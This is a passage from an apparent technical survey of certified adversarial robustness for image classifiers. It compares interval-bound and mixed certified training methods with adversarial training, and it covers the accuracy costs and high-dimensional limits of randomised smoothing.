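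Jovanović and colleagues tried to smooth the loss. They made CROWN continuous by holding its lower lines fixed, and replaced abrupt switches with gradual ones in other relaxations. Removing one defect usually introduced another or loosened the bound, and none of the variants beat IBP. They also deliberately loosened IBP. One version was loosened evenly, while others had somewhat tighter bounds but contained jumps. At one setting, certified accuracy on MNIST was 80.0% without jumps, 81.8% with a few and 57.0% with very many, so a few jumps are tolerable if they come with tighter bounds.

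Zhang and colleagues had offered another explanation, that linear relaxations restrict the weights too much. They steadily raised ε while training an MNIST network with the convex outer polytope. The weights in one layer stayed about the same size until ε reached about 0.2, then began to shrink just as the certified error began to rise. When the network was trained with CROWN-IBP instead, the weights kept growing. Both explanations may be right, since a poor loss landscape could also produce small weights.

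Training starts with the CROWN-IBP bound, which is tighter than the IBP bound early on, when IBP is unstable, and can then move gradually to IBP. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP training lowered the certified error from 55.9% to 46.0%.

### Which functions can intervals certify?

Even a perfect optimiser could not remove every limit of IBP. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, +1 and −1. The points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at every radius below 1. The function 1 − |x| achieves this with two ReLU units. But on the interval from −r to r, IBP computes a lower bound of 1 − 2r, while the function's true minimum is 1 − r, so IBP certifies the middle point only for r below one half.

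Other networks do better, but Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network lets IBP certify all three points at every radius below 1. Such a network would have to equal zero at both −1 and 1, where the label changes. They show that whenever two inputs share an output, the IBP bounds for some interval strictly between them include that output. Here the shared output is zero, so IBP fails to certify the middle point at some radius below 1.

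The limit is much stricter for networks with one hidden layer. If points 2 apart have alternating labels, IBP cannot certify 2/α + 5 or more of them at radius α for any such network. At α = 0.1, that rules out certifying 25 or more points. Each time the network's output changes direction, it needs slopes that cancel earlier ones, but IBP adds up their absolute values instead of letting them cancel.

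Mirman and colleagues use these theorems to explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60% at the time, while standard accuracy was above 95%. The three-point result doesn't support so broad an explanation, because it requires certification all the way to half the distance between classes. For CIFAR-10 training images, the half-distance that Yang and colleagues measured is more than three times the usual budget. Earlier work that Mirman and colleagues cite proves that any continuous function can be approximated by a network that IBP can analyse as precisely as one likes, and two hidden layers are enough. A certifiable network therefore exists for the training images at the usual budgets. The proofs don't limit its size, and they don't show that training will find it or how well it would classify new images.

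### Width, depth and smaller boxes

Variation in images is concentrated in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so networks usually benefit from compressing them, but compression loosens IBP's bounds. Mao and colleagues analyse data in a random k-dimensional subspace of a much larger space, which a linear network compresses to k numbers and then reconstructs without error. IBP multiplies the radius of the input box by about 2k/π, or 32 for k = 50, while the smallest box around the true outputs grows only about 5.6 times. A layer as wide as the input can copy the data and avoid both increases.

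This suggests making certified networks wide and only moderately deep. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found that the share of training images certified by IBP peaked at seven layers. The share kept rising with width, though ever more slowly, up to 16 times the standard width. On test images, widening the network raised certified accuracy in ten of eleven comparisons, but never by more than 1.2 points.

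Shrinking the box has a larger effect. The SABR method searches for an adversarial example and propagates a small box around it instead of the whole perturbation set. The loss is then not a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a separate verifier must prove robustness after training. Mao and colleagues found that the tightness of the bounds depends more on the size of the propagated box than on ε. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, reducing the box to about 40% of its full width improved both standard and certified accuracy.

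Most leading methods now combine an attack with IBP in a similar way. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first train a teacher network adversarially. They then give a second network attacked images and train it to match the teacher's predictions on the clean versions, adding the IBP loss with an adjustable weight. The teacher helps preserve accuracy, and the IBP term keeps the second network simple enough to verify.

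## Certified and adversarial training compared

In their 2023 comparison, De Bartolomeis and colleagues measured how much standard and robust accuracy networks lose when certified training replaces adversarial training.

### Four certified methods on three image tasks

The experiments used a six-layer convolutional network on MNIST, a small residual network on CIFAR-10 and a wide residual network on Tiny ImageNet. The certified methods were IBP, CROWN-IBP, the convex outer adversarial polytope (COAP) and Fast-IBP, a version of IBP with better starting weights and a penalty that stabilises training. Adversarial training used ten steps of a PGD attack with an automatically adjusted step size. The evaluation used the most compute-intensive version of AutoAttack, which includes repeated restarts and a gradient-free search.

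The next table compares adversarial training with the best certified method for each task. It gives the largest increase in error, in percentage points, across the two kinds of attack.

| Task | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget | Extra standard error | Extra robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.75 | 2 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 36/255 | 25 | 15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 5/255 | 35 | 20 |

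COAP was too computationally demanding to run on Tiny ImageNet. The ℓ2 budgets are small because at larger ones certified training did little better than guessing.

MNIST under ℓ∞ attacks was the exception. At ε = 0.1, Fast-IBP had a robust error of 1.7%, compared with 2.1% for adversarial training. At ε = 0.4, the robust errors were 10.4% and 32.1%, although Fast-IBP still had the higher standard error (2.4% compared with 0.8%).

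The two large CIFAR-10 gaps come from ℓ2 attacks. De Bartolomeis and colleagues also list results for other budgets, which imply the following gaps. Each row uses the certified method with the lowest robust error.

| CIFAR-10 attack | Best certified method | Extra standard error | Extra robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | COAP | 17 | 5 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | Fast-IBP | 26 | 8 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 30 | −2.5 |
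| ℓ2, 18/255 | COAP | 13 | 7 |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | COAP | 25 | 15 |
| ℓ2, 72/255 | COAP | 40 | 24 |

At the largest ℓ∞ budget, CROWN-IBP and Fast-IBP had slightly lower robust errors than adversarial training, but more of their errors occurred without an attack. CROWN-IBP misclassified 53.9% of the images without an attack and another 13.4% under attack, while adversarial training misclassified 23.9% and another 45.9%. Its total robust error of 69.8% is a weak baseline, since Rice and colleagues had reached 43.2% in 2020 with early stopping, though against a weaker attack.

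The ranking of the certified methods depended on the attack. Under ℓ2 attacks of radius 36/255, the robust error was 45% for COAP, 68% for IBP, 78% for CROWN-IBP and 85% for Fast-IBP. The paradox of certified training, in which the loosest bounds train the best networks, therefore did not hold for ℓ2 attacks or for ℓ∞ attacks at 2/255.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) probably does badly against ℓ2 attacks because it encloses the ℓ2 ball in a much larger box. Suppose the first layer passes a CIFAR-10 image through unchanged. An ℓ2 attacker can change any one of the 3,072 values by ε, but only by leaving all the others alone. IBP gives every value the interval ±ε, so the bounds for later layers must cover all the values changing by ε at once, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 55ε. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every value by ε at once, so the same box is exact for that attack.

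### Concentric spheres

De Bartolomeis and colleagues studied what makes the gap larger, using a problem in which accuracy and robustness do not conflict. Each input lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, and its label is that sphere. The margin γ is the difference between the two radii. A rule that classifies inputs by their length makes no mistakes, even under attack, as long as ε is less than half of γ.

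The inputs had 10 dimensions. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units learned from 500 examples, and 10,000 new examples served as the test set. COAP represented certified training. They repeated each experiment five times and varied three things:

- **The budget.** With γ = 20 and ℓ2 attacks, the gaps in standard and robust error both grew steadily with ε. They also grew on CIFAR-10.
- **The margin.** With ε fixed at 4, the gaps grew as the spheres moved closer together, to 30 points of standard error and 35 points of robust error. There was no way to vary the margin of CIFAR-10.
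- **The direction of the attack.** The attacker could move an input by up to ε along any one of k random perpendicular directions. With ε = 5 and γ = 20, the gaps grew with k and reached 25 points of standard error and 45 points of robust error. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 2.5, they reached 15 and 5 points.

The third experiment tests alignment, which is the average cosine between the shortest path to the decision boundary and the closest direction the attacker can use. On the spheres, that path runs straight towards or away from the centre. The cosine averages about 0.26 when the attacker has one random direction and 0.61 when it has all ten. But each added direction also enlarges the perturbation set, so the experiment does not separate the effect of alignment from the effect of a larger set.

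A shortage of data does not explain the gap, because there were 50 examples per dimension and adversarial training learned a much better classifier from the same examples. The disadvantage of certified training here is therefore different from the small-sample effects described in earlier sections.

### How much unstable neurons explain

An earlier workshop paper by De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2022), *Certified Defences Hurt Generalisation*, proposed two causes for the gap: the large number of non-convex constraints that certified training relaxes, and strong alignment between the perturbations and the signal. It also reported that certified methods were less fair than adversarial training.

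The second cause resembles the directed attacks of Clarysse and colleagues, but alignment alone cannot produce a gap between certified and adversarial training. In a linear model, the worst-case loss has a closed form, so both methods minimise the same quantity and learn the same weights. They differ only when unstable neurons make the network nonlinear within the perturbation set.

In 2023, De Bartolomeis and colleagues counted the unstable neurons throughout training. The count rose with a larger budget, a higher alignment or a smaller margin, as did the error gap. They suggest that a tighter problem needs a boundary made of more linear pieces, which puts more switching points close to the training examples.

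An idealised network shows how this could work. Suppose it averages a very large number of ReLU units, each applied to the input's component along a random direction in 10 dimensions. The average is proportional to the input's length, so a threshold on the average separates the spheres perfectly. Let the inner sphere have radius 20 and let ε = 5. A unit is unstable when the input's component along its direction is between −5 and 5, which is true of 54% of the units for an input on the inner sphere.

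No perturbation can make the inner input longer than 25, but COAP's parallel lines allow lengths up to 30. A robust rule exists whenever the margin exceeds 10, but proving that this network is robust requires a margin of about 16.

For an input of length R, the overestimate is roughly

$$\frac{(d-1)\,\varepsilon^2}{2R}$$

as long as it is small. Halving ε to 2.5 reduces it from 5 to 1.3. The overestimate grows with dimension because an input of fixed length extends less far along a typical direction when there are more of them, and so more units are close to switching. Training may find a network with tighter bounds, so this calculation does not set a limit on what certified training can achieve. It does show why a larger budget or a smaller margin would hurt certified training more than adversarial training.

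The evidence from trained networks is only correlational, as De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while holding everything else fixed. The count is also a poor guide to the size of the gap. Networks trained with IBP have few unstable neurons but are still inaccurate, because keeping the count low restricts the weights.

### Losses that mix attacks and bounds

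The methods in the 2023 comparison minimise a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. Most newer methods rely on a separate verifier for the guarantee. The verifier divides a hard problem into cases, for example one where an unstable neuron is on and one where it is off, and bounds each case separately. Verification can take up to 1,000 seconds per image.

SABR propagates only a small box around an adversarial example, shifted if necessary to stay within the allowed perturbations. In the two-unit network of the previous section, the worst input is (0.9, 0.5), where the margin is 0.7, while IBP guarantees only 0.5. A box 40% as wide as the full one, placed in that corner, gives a bound of 0.62. The training loss is then 0.43, between the true worst-case loss of 0.40 and the IBP loss of 0.47. If PGD doesn't find the worst input, the small box may not contain it.

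MTL-IBP computes the loss under attack and the IBP loss separately and adds them with a weight α between 0 and 1:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}} .$$

Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, setting it to 1 gives IBP, and values in between give a compromise. The best α can be very small because the IBP loss is very large for networks that are hard to certify.

TAPS divides the network instead of the loss. It uses intervals for the first layers and a PGD attack for the rest, so that the intervals' overestimate partly cancels the attack's underestimate. STAPS does the same but starts from a small box like SABR's.

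AD-CERT, the distillation method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack loss in the weighted sum with a loss that trains the network to match the teacher's probabilities. In ordinary adversarial training, a larger margin always lowers the loss, whereas matching the teacher gives the margin a finite target. If the teacher assigns 80% to the true class and 10% to another, the target difference between their scores is ln 8, or about 2.1. Once the network reaches the target, the attack term no longer increases the margin, which may leave a smoother loss to combine with the bounds.

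### The same network, trained ten ways

Until recently, papers on certified training often compared their results with published figures obtained with different verifiers and less tuning. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the leading methods on one seven-layer convolutional network and tuned each systematically. They also corrected errors in how earlier programs rescaled the network's activations. Almost every method improved, and the advantage of the newer methods over plain IBP shrank.

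The table below shows their results for ℓ∞ attacks and those for AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues trained on the same kind of network. Each cell gives standard accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, in per cent. EDAC is a stronger variant of adversarial training.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.3 / – / – | 91.3 / – / – | 48.0 / – / – |
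| PGD | 88.7 / about 0 / 72.4 | 78.7 / about 0 / 35.9 | 46.8 / about 0 / 33.2 |
| EDAC | 89.2 / about 0 / 72.4 | 79.0 / about 0 / 42.5 | 46.8 / about 0 / 33.2 |
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 / 56.1 | 48.5 / 35.3 / 35.5 | 26.8 / 19.8 / 19.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 / 57.3 | 48.3 / 32.6 / 32.8 | 28.4 / 22.1 / 22.3 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 / 65.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 / 36.1 | 30.6 / 21.0 / 21.2 |
| TAPS | 74.4 / 61.3 / 62.6 | 50.0 / 35.3 / 35.7 | 28.6 / 21.6 / 21.7 |
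| STAPS | 77.1 / 64.2 / 66.1 | 51.5 / 35.1 / 35.5 | 30.6 / 22.3 / 22.6 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 / 67.7 | 54.3 / 35.4 / 36.0 | 36.0 / 27.7 / 28.5 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 / 68.4 | 53.7 / 35.8 / 36.7 | 40.1 / 28.2 / 31.1 |

For the adversarially trained networks, "about 0" means that the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its time limit. Their true robustness is between zero and their accuracy under attack. Mao and colleagues attacked these networks with AutoAttack, and the certified ones with PGD and the verifier's own search for counterexamples. They judge PGD plus the verifier's search to be slightly stronger than AutoAttack on certified networks, so the table may understate the certified methods' accuracy under attack a little.

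Mixing attacks with bounds in training clearly helped at small perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP was 11 points more accurate than IBP on unperturbed images and 12 points more accurate under attack. At 8/255, it was 6 points more accurate on unperturbed images but barely more accurate under attack.

The MNIST exception was weaker on this network. At ε = 0.1, PGD training had 99.0% accuracy under attack and the best certified method had 98.6%, whereas the best certified method had been ahead in 2023. At ε = 0.3, the best certified method in CTBench reached 94.7%, compared with 93.8% for PGD and 95.0% for EDAC.

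### One trade-off or many

Each method has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing methods at a single setting each can make one look better or worse than it is. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of settings at which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling.

They trained up to 300 networks per method and task, in three separate searches that used earlier results to choose the next settings. During the search they estimated certified accuracy with quick bounds, and they ran the slow verifier only on the most promising networks. The table gives the standard and certified accuracy, in per cent, of one point from each front, selected for comparison with CTBench.

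| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 56.1 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

CROWN-IBP gained almost 9 points of standard accuracy and almost 4 of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. For this setting, Kaulen and colleagues tuned CROWN-IBP and also used a slower version that bounds the differences between class scores, while CTBench used a shortcut that bounds the loss directly. Part of the gain came from keeping some weight on the ordinary loss, which later work had dropped as unnecessary. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR gained more than 11 points of standard accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods had similar trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy, so Kaulen and colleagues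 conclude that progress at large perturbation budgets has stalled since IBP appeared.

Their results also qualify the claim by Melis and colleagues that AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy of any ReLU network on these benchmarks. On Tiny ImageNet, another point on the SABR front has 40.6% standard and 28.9% certified accuracy, both higher than AD-CERT's. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT still has the highest certified accuracy at both budgets.

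Most of these figures are probably too high. Researchers commonly choose settings using the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to make their figures comparable. When they instead used a fifth of the training images to choose settings, every front at 2/255 and almost every front at 8/255 was worse. The certified methods are therefore probably further behind on truly new images than in the tables, unless the adversarial baselines benefited from the same practice.

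### The cost of robustness and the cost of proof

A certified network loses accuracy both because it has to be robust and because it has to be simple enough for a verifier to prove that robustness. We can separate the two losses in the results of Melis and colleagues, because their teacher and certified student have the same design. The next table adds the standard networks from CTBench.

| Task | Standard accuracy: standard training → teacher → student | Accuracy under attack: teacher → student |
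|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5% → 99.4% → 98.9% | 93.8% → 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% → 88.7% → 79.2% | 72.4% → 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% → 73.6% → 53.7% | 42.0% → 36.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% → 46.8% → 40.1% | 33.2% → 31.1% |

At the small perturbation budgets, most of the accuracy loss comes from requiring provable robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, making the network robust lowers standard accuracy by 2.6 points, and making that robustness provable lowers it by another 9.5. At 8/255 the two drops are about equal, at 18 and 20 points. They are 12 and 25 points when measured from the EDAC network in CTBench, which is more accurate than this teacher.

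An experiment without the IBP term supports this division. At 2/255, a student that learned only from the teacher and the attacked images had 88.6% standard accuracy and 73.6% under attack. A student trained with the IBP term had 79.2% and 68.4%. Both students had the same teacher and network design, so the IBP bounds account for nearly all of the drop.

The 2023 finding about standard error therefore still holds. Even the most accurate CIFAR-10 network that Kaulen and colleagues list at 2/255, trained with SABR, has 82.0% standard accuracy, compared with 88.7% for PGD training. Their search did not include adversarial training as a baseline, but modest differences in tuning could not explain a gap this large.

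The finding about robust error holds for colour images at small budgets, though the gap is now smaller. On Tiny ImageNet it is about 2 points, compared with up to 20 in 2023, although the networks differ. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the result depends on which adversarial training method is used for comparison. MTL-IBP and PGD training have the same accuracy under attack, about 36%, but PGD training is 24 points more accurate on unperturbed images. EDAC is more accurate than MTL-IBP both under attack and on unperturbed images.

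The size of the remaining gap depends partly on how much certified accuracy the modeller wants. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST, which trains the student to match the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. On Tiny ImageNet, CC-DIST had 32.7% accuracy under attack, half a percentage point below the teacher. But its certified accuracy was 23.6%, compared with 27.7% for AD-CERT in the same experiment.

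The accuracy lost to certified training also depends on the kind of network. SortNet replaces ReLU units with a design that cannot amplify a perturbation, and Melis and colleagues cite a certified accuracy of 40.4% for it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This guaranteed accuracy is within about 2 points of what the best adversarially trained network in CTBench achieves under attack. However, SortNet's standard accuracy is only 54.8%, and at 2/255 its standard and certified accuracy are both lower than those of the newer ReLU methods.

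CTBench and both 2026 papers test only ℓ∞ attacks, so it remains unclear whether mixed losses also reduce the gap under ℓ2 attacks, where the 2023 gaps on CIFAR-10 were largest.

### Using bounds without needing a proof

Certified losses can sometimes improve robustness under attack. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tuned these losses for that purpose instead of for certified accuracy. They started from adversarial training with single-step attacks, which takes little compute but is prone to catastrophic overfitting.

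De Palma and colleagues' main method, Exp-IBP, multiplies powers of the attack loss and the IBP loss instead of adding the two. It prevented catastrophic overfitting in common test settings, and in some it matched or beat adversarial training with five PGD steps. A possible reason is that networks trained on multi-step attacks are closer to linear around each input, which also makes their interval bounds tighter. Consistent with this, they found that the IBP loss was lower after training with more attack steps, even though that training did not use the bounds.

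With shallower networks and longer training, pure IBP was more robust than training with ten PGD steps at large budgets on CIFAR-10. De Bartolomeis and colleagues also found certified training more robust to attack in this region, using a small residual network. To reduce computation, De Palma and colleagues also propose a simpler penalty, ForwAbs, which needs only one extra evaluation of the network and likewise prevents catastrophic overfitting.

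## Randomised smoothing and the cost of noise in high dimensions

The bounds and verifiers of the previous two sections track perturbations through a network layer by layer, which works only for fairly small networks. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise to each, classifies each one with a network (the base classifier), and returns the class with the most votes. A small perturbation to the input barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much.

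### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much the vote can change under ℓ2 attacks. Let the noise have standard deviation σ in every pixel, and let the base classifier give the winning class at least a share p of the votes, with p above one half. Then no perturbation shorter than

$$\varepsilon_{cert}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

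changes the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5, and the classifier labels 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 89.7%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.265, or about 0.63.

In the proof, the worst case is the base classifier whose vote for "cat" falls fastest as the input moves. This is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. A perturbation of length 0.4 moves the input by 0.8σ, so in this worst case the vote falls to Φ(1.265 − 0.8), or 68%. At length 0.63 it falls to one half. Because such a classifier exists, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone.

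If the base classifier is linear and has two classes, smoothing doesn't change its predictions, and the formula gives the true distance to the boundary. Any accuracy lost to smoothing therefore comes from bent boundaries or from the difficulty of classifying noisy images.

A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with 75% of the votes on every input. All of its predictions would be certified, even though the classifier is useless. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but a user who doesn't know the true label can't tell whether a certified prediction is correct.

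### Why a larger radius costs accuracy

To certify a radius of 1, one class must win 99.997% of the votes at σ = 0.25, 97.7% at σ = 0.5 and 84.1% at σ = 1. More votes are a poor substitute for more noise, because 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of about 3.8σ and reaching 5σ would take 24 million.

More noise also hides the details that distinguish the classes. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results from 2019 show the effect:

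| σ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy at the ℓ2 radii where this σ did best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 |
| 1 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at σ = 0.5 the noise has a length of about 194, roughly a hundred times the radii certified at that noise level. A training set of clean photographs contains nothing like these inputs, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images.

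### Shrinking decision regions

Voting also changes the shape of each class's region. A flat boundary stays where it is, because half of the noisy copies of a point on the boundary fall on each side. Near the tip of a corner, most copies of a point inside the region fall outside it. With two classes and a right-angled corner in two dimensions, a point equally far from both sides keeps its class only if it is at least 0.55σ from each. If 100 mutually perpendicular faces meet at the corner, the point must be at least 2.46σ from each.

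Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, prove when such shrinking must occur:

- A class region that fits inside a ball of radius R disappears completely once σ exceeds R√(c/d), where c is the number of classes. The noise has a length of about σ√d, so even at the centre of the ball most copies land outside.
- A region that extends without limit but fits inside a sufficiently narrow cone shrinks at the tip, by an amount proportional to σ for an exact cone. With two classes, any cone narrower than a half-space is narrow enough. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, its sides must be less than about 83° from its axis.

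All valid images fit inside a ball of radius √d/2. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that a class whose region lies within that ball loses all its certificates once σ reaches 0.71, whatever the dimension. But Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet network still had 44% standard accuracy at σ = 1, so many of its class regions must extend well beyond the valid images. Training on noisy images encourages this, because the noise pushes most of them outside the valid range.

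Such training reduces the harm without removing it. On CIFAR-10, Mohapatra and colleagues used the same σ in training and voting, and measured the accuracy of each class separately:

| σ | Lowest class accuracy | Highest class accuracy | Mean certified radius, correct images | Mean certified radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 89% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
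| 0.50 | 42% | 82% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 21% | 73% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | 1% | 41% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

The last column counts each misclassified image as having a radius of zero. Its ratio to the previous column implies that overall accuracy fell from about 82% to 18%. Above σ = 0.5, the larger radius on correctly classified images no longer makes up for the additional errors. The losses also differ between classes. Without noise, accuracy on the ten classes ranged from 78% to 96%, a gap of 18 points, and at σ = 1 the gap was 52 points.

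With networks trained only on clean images, more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy at σ = 0.5. Training on noisy images expands compact classes, which partly offsets the shrinking. The training loss penalises errors on every noisy copy, whereas the smoothed classifier needs only a majority of copies to be classified correctly. Training on ten noisy copies of each image instead of one raised the lowest class accuracy at σ = 0.25 from 55% to 68%, but using 50 copies lowered it to 48%.

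### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

An ℓ∞ attacker who changes every pixel by ε moves the input an ℓ2 distance of ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate therefore covers ℓ∞ attacks only up to its radius divided by √d. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ attacks up to 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33/255 on ImageNet. Covering the common ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. That radius would require a σ of at least 1.6, even if the base classifier predicted the same class for all 100,000 noisy copies of the image.

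The conversion is still useful for small images and small perturbations. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, combined smoothing with TRADES on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 2/255. They reached 62.6% certified and 78.8% standard accuracy, slightly below the best deterministic certificates in the previous section.

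### Could a different noise distribution do better?

Three papers from 2020 prove limits on what any replacement for Gaussian noise could achieve against ℓ∞ attacks. Their results cover different kinds of noise.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume that every pixel receives independent noise from the same symmetric distribution. Their proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the pixels. The noise changes this sum by about σ√d, because positive and negative errors mostly cancel, while an attacker who raises every pixel by ε changes it by εd. The attack therefore succeeds once ε is a moderate multiple of σ/√d. With two classes and 90% of the votes for the winner, their bound limits the certified ℓ∞ radius to at most 1.75 times the radius that Gaussian noise of the same variance certifies.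 Uniform noise certifies a much smaller radius, less than 0.15/255 at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, even if the vote is unanimous.

Blum and colleagues prove that for an ℓ∞ guarantee to hold for every base classifier, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to d in 99% of the pixels. Their result covers any noise distribution, including noise correlated between pixels, as long as it is the same for every input. The noise distribution must overlap heavily with a shifted copy of itself, since otherwise some base classifier could separate the two and the vote would change. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the input by a distance of order ε√d in at least d/2 perpendicular directions, so the noise must be wide in all of them.

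For ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, with the winning class ahead by 50 percentage points, the inequality requires typical noise of at least 0.30 per pixel, whereas Gaussian smoothing needs 9.0. A better distribution could in principle close some of this gap, but it couldn't change how the required noise grows with d.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, also let the noise distribution vary from input to input. They impose two conditions:

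- If a class has a share of at least 1/2 + s at some input, it keeps at least half the votes everywhere within the certified radius.
- For any two inputs at a distance of at least 1, some base classifier receives clearly different vote shares on them.

When s is small enough relative to the difference in the second condition, the ℓ∞ radius is at most of order 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.

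The second condition is quite demanding for ℓ∞ attacks, although Yang, Duan and colleagues call it very mild. Two images that differ in a single pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so under this condition the noise must leave them distinguishable. Classifying photographs does not require telling such images apart, so noise strong enough to obscure each pixel may still leave the picture recognisable to a network that combines many pixels.

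In one experiment, Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels across and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. Certified accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks stayed about the same, even though the largest images had four times as many dimensions as the originals. Neighbouring pixels in an enlarged image carry nearly the same information, so a network can average out the additional noise. Real high-resolution photographs also contain new detail, and more noise destroys some of it. The theorems establish how much noise smoothing needs, but the resulting loss of accuracy depends on how redundant the information in an image is.

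Changing the noise distribution can help against other attacks. Yang, Duan and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet against ℓ1 attacks of radius 1 from 40% with Laplace noise to 49% with uniform noise. Against ℓ∞ attacks, they suggest using more information about the base classifier than its vote share, although one existing method that does so is about 100 times slower.

Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension before smoothing, and two later papers do this. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) smooths in a low-dimensional space that leaves out features with little statistical importance, which attackers could otherwise exploit. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proves an ℓ2 guarantee for the original input.

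### Removing the noise before classification

The radius formula holds for any base classifier, including one that first removes noise from the image. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this idea, placing a specially trained denoiser in front of an ordinary pretrained network. The network then receives images close to those it was trained on, so it needs no retraining.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise. Combined with an off-the-shelf classifier, the diffusion model gave 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The best previous method of any kind had reached 57%, and Cohen and colleagues 49%. Much of the earlier loss in accuracy therefore came from base classifiers that handled noise poorly, not from the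 noise destroying information. However, the certificate still guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.33/255.

A denoiser can't recover information that noise has destroyed, and sometimes it adds details that weren't in the original image. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) found that denoised images often no longer show their original class. Its method identifies these images by the classifier's low confidence and fine-tunes the classifier on the others. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than earlier denoising methods at every ℓ2 radius on benchmarks including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the 71% reported in 2022 is no longer the record.

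Work from 2025 deals with the remaining errors in several ways:

- *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses images that look unfamiliar to the classifier because the diffusion model has misjudged the noise. Training the classifier for such errors raised certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 1.25 to 92.0%, from 89.8% for the best earlier method.
- *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and tests noise levels from 1.0 to 2.0. Taking a vote over five denoised versions instead of using one raised certified accuracy but lowered standard accuracy, because voting helped most on easy images.
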